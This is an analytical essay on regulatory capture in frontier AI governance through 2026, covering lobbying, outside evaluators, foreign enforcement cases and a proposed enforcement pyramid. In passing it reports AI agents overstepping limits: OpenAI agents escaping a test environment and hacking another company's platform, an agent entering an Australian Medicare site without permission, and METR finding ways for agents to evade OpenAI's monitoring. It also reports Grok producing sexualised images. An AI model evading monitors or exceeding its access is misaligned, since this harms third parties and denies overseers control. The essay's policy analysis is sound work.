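The suspicion that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate is nearly as old as federal regulation in the United States. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney thought the commission would satisfy "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" with very little actual supervision, and would increasingly adopt the railroads' views as it got older.

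The economist George Stigler turned this suspicion into a theory in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his main claim was that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it mainly to their own benefit. They add that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. In Stigler's account, an industry wants things only a state can provide, such as a barrier against new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. His examples included weight limits for trucks and licenses for occupations.

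Stigler thought researchers could work out the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too easy, because almost any regulation makes somebody richer. They set a higher standard. Someone who alleges capture should

- say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could refute
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
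- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Very few accusations of regulatory capture pass this test. Olney's letter fails it because the letter only records what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly which routes. Even there, they find intent and action hard to prove.

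Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or starting again. Stigler worried mostly about industries that acquire rules to keep competitors out, but an industry can also get officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In cultural capture, officials have dealt with an industry for so long that they think like the people who work in it.

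Regulatory capture is difficult to test for in AI because the test first requires a definition of the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Congress has passed hardly anything on military uses of AI or on when a lab may release a model, so nobody can show that officials departed from the public interest as Congress defined it. A lab or an official who did capture the process would therefore be hard to catch.

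### Why some capture might be good

Responsive regulation makes capture more likely, because the repeated dealings and discretion that help a regulator and a firm cooperate also encourage capture and corruption. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, move them between jobs, or have one agency cover several industries, but these all make cooperation harder. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposes bringing in a public interest group instead. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same power to sue or prosecute.

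They found, to their surprise, that some capture is desirable. They changed the prisoner's dilemma so that a captured regulator gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. The firm moves first, because it lobbies and chooses its conduct before the regulator responds.

Suppose each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the lab cooperates, the regulator values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 5(1 − α), so it cooperates if α is above 0.2. If the lab defects, the regulator values leniency (cooperating) at 5α and punishment (defecting) at 2, so it punishes if α is below 0.4.

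| Weight on the lab's payoff (α) | Response to a cooperative lab | Response to a lab that cheats | What the lab does | Payoff to lab | Payoff to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes advantage of it | Punishes it | Cheats | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | Cooperates | Punishes it | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | Cooperates | Lets it cheat | Cheats | 5 | 0 |

The public's payoff here is what an uncaptured regulator would get. A regulator with no sympathy for the lab exploits any concession, so the lab makes none. A little sympathy makes the lab willing to concede, but too much lets it do as it likes. The June dispute partly resembles the no-sympathy case in the top row, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch and lost the product anyway.

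The result depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, as in the usual version of the game, no value of α works, because the regulator stops punishing cheats before it stops wanting to exploit cooperative labs. A lab whose lobbying has moved the regulator to the middle row also has an incentive to keep lobbying until the regulator reaches the bottom row. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to help prevent that. They called their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds.

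One criticism is that the groups can also be captured, or can capture the regulator themselves. Carpenter and Moss point out that unions and activists may care more about safety or the environment than the public does, and may pull regulation toward their own preferences. Their book also has a chapter on the capture of academics. Choosing which groups get a seat also excludes others, and critics of the US Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules complained that the talks were a "closed shop".

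Ayres and Braithwaite's main answer is that other groups should be able to contest the seat. Their example is Australia's consumer federation, which could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined to join some others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes, so the members knew it might turn up. Ayres and Braithwaite also mention proposals to let voters choose the groups, through party platforms or through vouchers that citizens assign to the groups they prefer.

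### Labs that steer the state

AI companies spent far more on influence in 2026 than before. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian site digi.no, summarizes Financial Times figures for the first half of the year, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's lobbying spending in the third quarter. The largest sums went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total for those sums.

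| Who spent it | On what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | The same | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| Google | The same | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | The same | About $5 million | digi.no |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
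| Meta | The same | $5.9 million | Gold |
| AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, 2026 elections | $79 million | Stan |

Two networks of super PACs with opposing aims spent most of the election money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. Public First's spending contradicts the claim, made by an advocate quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

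The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The intent behind the AI industry's election spending is easy to establish. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Carpenter and Moss list the use of federal power to cancel state rules among the tools of corrosive capture. But they think deregulation approved by voters is less likely to count as capture, and there is no policy shift to explain in this case because Congress has not overridden the state laws. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*,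 White (2026) calculates that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. The spending may still have frightened some legislators out of proposing bills, which election results wouldn't show.

Labs can probably steer the state more effectively with expertise than with money. Few people outside the labs know how to test a frontier model, so officials depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Anthropic worked with agencies on the approach behind the June executive order. The government's testing window shrank from 90 days in a draft to 30 days after the industry reportedly objected. This change moved toward what the industry wanted, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that testers need the longer period or that the objections caused the change. The FDA also negotiates its review deadlines with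 the companies whose fees pay for the reviews, but it publishes the result.

### Officials who bend labs

In a footnote, Ayres and Braithwaite remarked that scholars rarely consider "reverse capture", in which an agency gets a firm's managers to serve the agency's interests. The managers give in to strict enforcement and don't retaliate, even if their shareholders would prefer them to. A possible motive, given in another footnote, is that executives often accept demands they consider unreasonable to avoid a confrontation.

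The 2026 disputes fit this account better than Stigler's. The Pentagon put its terms into contracts that labs wanted, and the White House reportedly began to choose who gets early access to new models. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 on request, and Anthropic made its promises to the government while it couldn't sell its main product.

Making companies do things they dislike is often an ordinary part of governing. If GPT-5.6 needed a cautious release, the public gained from OpenAI's compliance. This would be "capture" only if officials used their power for something other than the public interest, such as favouring friendly companies on the access lists. No published evidence shows that they did, but the criteria for the lists are secret, so outsiders can't check.

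The best evidence of a bad motive is Judge Lin's finding of retaliation in the Pentagon case, although the appeals court in Washington saw no retaliation in the designation it reviewed. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas could be ordinary enforcement or another form of pressure, but they are weak evidence of a campaign against Anthropic because OpenAI received one too.

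### Labs that use the state against a rival

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His theory, essentially Stigler's, was that a lab that frightens the public gets expensive rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Anthropic campaigns for stricter rules that would cover its competitors. However, the state laws in dispute apply to large developers, including Anthropic, and leave start-ups mostly alone. Anthropic also lost a major customer by insisting on its own limits. These facts don't show that its motives are pure, but someone who makes Sacks's accusation should be able to name a rule that hurts Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic and doesn't make the public safer.

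Critics also suspect Anthropic's rivals of regulatory capture. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but its critics have not shown that it helped cause the exclusion. Unnamed companies called officials before the June export controls. If one of them was a competing lab that exaggerated the danger, this would be the year's clearest case of capture, but nobody has shown that.

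Regulators should let rivals complain, because rivals are often the first to understand what is wrong with a product. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that small unregulated firms might be the best guards against a dominant firm capturing its regulator, since they lose the most when that happens. But regulators should check the complaints independently. Once the FCC had a test for other companies' telephones, AT&T gained much less from warning about them.

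### What publicity changes

Public attention exposed some bargains in 2026. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their agreement after people objected, and a lawsuit led to Michael's emails to Amodei appearing in a public court order. Publicity also made election spending less effective. Sledge reports that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, most of it in close races. As voters grew angrier about data centres and jobs, the networks cut back, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

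Lobbying grew in the same months, so some of the pressure may have moved out of public view. A public dispute can also distract people from the rules that follow it. Olney valued the railroad commission because it looked like supervision. The June shutdown also looked like supervision, of a very strict kind, but it was followed by a testing framework that only the participating companies can read.

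A lab might also stage a conflict for publicity. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did attract new users, but the company expected the government's response to cost it billions of dollars, so this would have been a very expensive way to get publicity. A lab could do it at less expense by loudly refusing a demand that the government was never going to enforce.

Flattery is a more realistic worry. Other labs have learned from Hegseth and Michael that officials may hold a lab's public criticism against it, whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic. Officials in a public fight also want to be seen to win, and a lab can help by thanking them and calling the result a success. A lab could try this with very little effort, though no document from 2026 shows one getting a milder limit this way.

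### Who else is watching?

Several third parties now have some part in these decisions.

| Third party | Access | Right to publish | Who pays | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Yes, with narrow redactions | Donors | None |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within an agreed scope | Yes, but OpenAI can redact secrets and request delays | Donors or investors, depending on the assessor | None |
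| Government testing institutes | Whatever labs agree to give | Britain's publishes, but the US paused its public reports | Taxpayers | None of their own |
| Lab employees | Very good | Limited by confidentiality and the risk to their jobs | The labs | None, except by refusing to work |
| Public Citizen and its co-plaintiffs | Public information so far | Yes | Mostly donors | Only if a judge agrees |

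METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, has the best access of any outside organization. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, six METR staff get employee-like access and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR is a nonprofit and has said that it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

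In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic has been an investor in Goodfire, a private company, since 2025. Because a competitor of OpenAI partly owns Goodfire, there is reason to check Goodfire's findings, but Goodfire is also less likely to be lenient with OpenAI.

METR has so far been willing to criticize its hosts. Five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR wrote in a published review that the company's report on misalignment risk was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although it agreed that the risk was probably low. Two days later, METR reported that it had found several ways for OpenAI's AI agents to avoid the company's monitoring, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (a kind of training) when the tests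 began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models, so an evaluator can improve a lab's conduct even without the power to stop it.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, METR's staff have no regulator behind them that can issue orders. People who work beside a company's staff every day may also start to think like them. Carpenter and Moss cite financial regulation as a field where scholars suspect this kind of cultural capture. Both labs' arrangements are voluntary, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be careful about how it criticizes them.

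Government institutes don't depend on donors or labs for money, but they depend on politicians. The UK AI Security Institute has published a report on how models are becoming harder to monitor, which included pre-release tests of a Claude model. CAISI, its American counterpart, had to pause its public reports. CAISI can't block a model itself, although the Commerce secretary, who oversees it, found a way to do so in June.

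Employees have less formal standing than any of these groups, but they probably affected a limit in 2026. Some OpenAI and Google workers backed Anthropic, a competitor, in an open letter and a court brief. This support for a competitor, with little to gain personally, made them more credible than either company's executives. But labs hire and pay these employees, and can fire them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a more formal system of outside checking. The government would authorize private bodies to certify labs that opt in, and certified labs would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Several certifiers could compete, which helps if one becomes lazy or biased but also lets labs look for the most lenient one, a problem Ball recognizes and tries to prevent. Ball's certifiers would be professional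 inspectors rather than the representatives of the public that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits argue that the labs forced them to divert resources from other work.

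Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies themselves. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also describes how, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. Using the companies' own statements is effective advocacy, but it could lead the labs' lawyers to conclude that executives should say less about risk.

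The plaintiffs may have made such an extreme request as a total freeze partly because their position is weak. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the political scientist Joel Rogers's argument that groups with little power act destructively because they have no milder sanctions, so that "people stand on their rights because they have nothing else to stand on". A group with a permanent seat in negotiations could ask for a better test or a later release date instead. An order against these five companies would also help every developer that the plaintiffs did not sue, whether or not they intended this.

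None of these groups has everything that tripartism requires. METR has access to the labs' internal information but can't take them to court on the public's behalf. Public Citizen has gone to court with little inside information, but if the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which would give them some of what METR's staff can already read.

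## What difference do rules written in advance make?

Public Citizen and its co-plaintiffs had to rely on unfair competition law because no American statute sets a level of danger at which a lab must hold a model back. Other governments have had AI disputes where a more specific law was already in force. Those laws usually made the argument narrower and easier to follow, but rarely short.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT, 2023

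On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018 and lets regulators halt data processing immediately. Each of its complaints corresponded to a duty in the GDPR. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, let ChatGPT give false information about real people, and did not check users' ages.

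Less than two weeks later the Garante published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask new users their age. It met enough of the conditions to return on April 28. The suspension lasted ten days longer than the June 2026 controls on Fable 5, so the GDPR did not make the dispute quick. But before the suspension was half over, OpenAI and any competitor that wanted to avoid a similar order knew what they had to do.

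The GDPR set a procedure and narrowed the dispute to a few questions. The largest was when a company may train a model on personal data from the web. The GDPR left that question open because it was not written with chatbots in mind, and lawyers still disagreed about the answer. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

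### Meta refuses to sign, 2025

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission had experts write a voluntary code of practice to show companies how they could meet these duties. It came out on July 10, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Eight days later, Meta's head of global affairs announced that the company would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

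Nobody threatened Meta or took away a product. A company that signs the code can use it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions. Meta still had to obey the Act, so the dispute was only about how to show compliance. This is the clearest example of a law narrowing a dispute, but it was an easy one. The Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules only since August 2026, so we don't yet know how calm the disagreement will stay now that companies can be fined.

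### Grok's sexualised images, 2026

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The dispute was about how much X should have done to prevent images like these, as there was little doubt that they were illegal.

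Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 a week later. By January 15, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open. X also faced an outcry in many countries, so British law only partly explains the change. Musk said Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

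Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the procedure that the Act gives both sides. Ofcom gathers evidence using legally binding requests and publishes a provisional finding if it thinks X broke the law. X can then answer in full before Ofcom decides. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

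Ofcom was still gathering evidence in mid-October, nine months after its investigation began. It had found that some pornography was visible to accounts that had not proved their age, and X fixed this at once. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still making sexualised images, even when users said the person had not consented. X got the fair hearing that Anthropic did not get in June, but the delay also harmed people in the photographs.

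The Act also had a gap. It covers only services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography, so Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate Grok on X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. Ofcom said any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. Export law had a similar gap in June, since it did not clearly cover remote access to a model, but the Commerce Department acted as if it did. Ofcom's approach was slower, but it left the decision to politicians whom voters can remove.

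The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The DSA also requires a risk report before a platform adds a feature that could critically change those risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If Vergnolle is right that Grok belonged in those reports, X ignored the most relevant part of the law. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

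An earlier DSA case suggests what a decision might lead to. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). This followed the sequence recommended in responsive regulation, punishment and then repair. But X also asked a court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The DSA therefore provided a procedure for the dispute but did not prevent it from becoming a dispute between governments.

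The EU also amended its AI Act, which since December 2 has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that a general-purpose system can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards against these images, such as abuse detection.

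Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new provision or should have enforced the DSA harder. The new ban adds to the DSA by applying to the AI system itself, so a regulator no longer has to show that Grok is part of X. Enforcement is a problem for both laws. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

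### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia found that its rules didn't cover an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government website for Medicare statistics without permission. This happened in June 2026, but OpenAI revealed it only in September, as The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported.

The government ordered a review and on November 10 accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence would suit this kind of incident. OpenAI said the break-in was unintentional, and prosecutors would not have to prove intent, only that the company had not done enough to stop its agent.

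The Australian government said it would create a regulator and make companies report breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027 and says it would also include independent evaluations of models. There is no reporting rule or start date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government announced its plan about two months after it heard about the OpenAI breach, and did not restrict anyone's product in the meantime.

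### From a veto to three state laws

American states have turned one long public dispute into law. It began in February 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Anthropic eventually wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency backed by outside checks. Newsom signed another bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

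- SB 1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down, a yearly outside audit, and a report on any safety incident within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.
- SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and may not punish whistleblowers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.
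- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
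- Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit of large developers, the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois therefore brought back the audits that California dropped, but not California's release limit, and the laws that survived are mainly about disclosure. They would have helped outsiders judge Fable 5's safeguards in June, but would not have settled whether the jailbreak was serious enough to take the model off the market.

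SB 53's reporting rule was also in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. It requires reports to California's emergency office, mostly for incidents that kill or injure someone or point to a possible catastrophe. The break-in at the portal, a foreign statistics website, probably didn't qualify. Legislators can write a reporting rule in advance and still fail to cover the first incident that makes people want one.

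### Contracts and bills in Washington

The federal government has been writing its own terms for AI suppliers. In March 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the General Services Administration published a draft clause for civilian agencies. The clause would bar refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies. It would also extend "any lawful use" to those agencies by requiring suppliers to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

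The clause would be closer to a rule written in advance than Hegseth's January memorandum was, because the agency asked for comments and a lab could decide not to bid. But it would give the government sole power to decide the limits. It would also be hard to apply to a model whose refusals come from training. When Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was a discretionary policy, a sensible safeguard or a mistake by the model.

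Congress has not gone as far. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported in November. The House had already passed its January bill on remote access. None of these proposals is law, and none would establish when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model or which lawful military uses a supplier may rule out.

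### What the labs proposed in late 2026

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI announced ideas for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

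A lab sets these release and research limits for itself, so it can lift them whenever it likes, and they affect only that company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its reply to Amodei that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that several labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after someone has shown that the safeguards for the next stage are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the labs would measure progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

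Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8, so lower is better. The measure is attractive because it is exact, takes little compute, and falls quite smoothly as models improve during ordinary pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text).

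Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If labs agreed not to go below a perplexity of 8, a lab could stop pretraining at 8 and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make the model a much better programmer without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan therefore expects such a limit to push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

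Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons to prefer a different measure, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several warning signs, but it would be a poor legal limit by itself, for much the same reason that an immune cell count was a poor guide to AZT. The labs would also need the government's help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

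### An enforcement pyramid for frontier AI

Responsive regulation needs a known rule and steps between a polite question and a shutdown. The disputes above suggest possible steps for handling a weakness in a released model. The table lists them from the lowest level up, and the numbers of days are guesses at what testers and labs could manage.

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
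|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inquiry | A credible report of a weakness, from anyone | Government testers | Lab answers in 2 days, testers report in 5 | None needed, because nothing changes for users |
| 2. Repair notice | Testers repeat the attack and find that it gives users dangerous help they can't get from other available tools | Head of the testing body | 14 days to repair | Outside expert panel, within 7 days |
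| 3. Fine | The lab misses the deadline or hid the weakness | An enforcement office separate from the testers | Decision within 60 days | Federal court |
| 4. Partial limit, such as blocking one function or admitting only verified users | Serious harm is likely before a repair is ready | Commerce secretary, on the testers' written finding | 14 days, renewable with published reasons | Federal judge, within 5 days |
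| 5. Withdrawal from sale | Testers find that a partial limit can't contain the danger | Federal judge, at the secretary's request | 30 days, then a new request | Appeals court, on a fast schedule |

An emergency rule would let the secretary go straight to level 4 or 5 for 72 hours without a judge's approval. The secretary would have to give the lab the evidence at the start and publish a summary before the 72 hours ended. The order would then lapse unless the testers confirmed the trigger and, for a withdrawal, a judge agreed.

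Much of this already exists elsewhere. The trigger for level 2 comes from the first criterion in the draft jailbreak scale that Anthropic wrote with its partners. The state laws set fines and reporting deadlines, and Ofcom already has to publish a provisional finding before it punishes anyone. Neither the company nor its rivals would decide whether the product was safe, as with the FCC's Part 68 test for telephone equipment.

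### The June 2026 case, level by level

Amazon's chief executive mentioned the Fable 5 workaround to the White House on Thursday, June 11. Under the pyramid, officials would have passed it to the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI and started an inquiry. Anthropic already had Amazon's report, so two days would have been enough for an answer.

If Lutnick had still feared the worst on Friday and had used the emergency rule at 5:21 p.m., when his real letter arrived, both models would have gone offline, as they did. But he would have had to send Anthropic the technical evidence with the order, and the order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15, unless the testers had confirmed the danger.

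The testers could have spent that weekend repeating Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If they had got the same results, the jailbreak would not have met the test for a repair notice, and Fable 5 would have come back after three days instead of 19. Anthropic might have built the new classifier anyway, but it would not have needed the classifier to bring Fable 5 back.

If the testers had instead found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities, the case would have gone to level 4. Lutnick could have limited Fable 5 to organizations that officials had checked, as he did with Mythos 5 on June 26. If that failed, Fable 5 could still have been withdrawn.

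The short expiry also makes quick action easier to defend, because officials don't need to be as sure of a danger when a mistaken limit would last three days instead of 18.

The weakest part of the design is the testers' independence. CAISI belongs to the department whose secretary would request the finding, and officials have already told it to pause its public reports. It would be safer to use a testing body outside the department, or at least to require that CAISI's findings become public after a fixed time. The pyramid also would not have addressed the other worry reported in June, that foreign customers might have ties to China. That worry has little to do with jailbreaks, and Commerce could handle it with a published export rule naming the users it fears.

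The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit on this pyramid, because nobody claimed that Claude was dangerous to the public. It needed a rule about what happens when a supplier declines a contract term. Such a rule could end the contract after a fixed notice period, so Anthropic would still have lost the Pentagon's business. It could also allow supply chain risk designations only when there is evidence of hostile acts, judged by someone who had not negotiated with the company.

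### Stale standards and gamed thresholds

A common objection to writing rules now is that they will soon be out of date. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that specific rules age quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators watch closely how labs apply them, and adding detail over time. One reason they give is that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can still judge whether a company's own practices are good enough.

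Computing thresholds are the best example of how rules written in advance become outdated. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that they work only while labs improve models mainly by pretraining them with more computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked used 10²⁶. According to Jared Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier. If that figure includes all their training, those models fall below the threshold in SB 53.

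A legislature can reduce the problem by setting the procedure in law and leaving the tests to people who can revise them every few months. But a lab then can't know years ahead which test it will have to pass.

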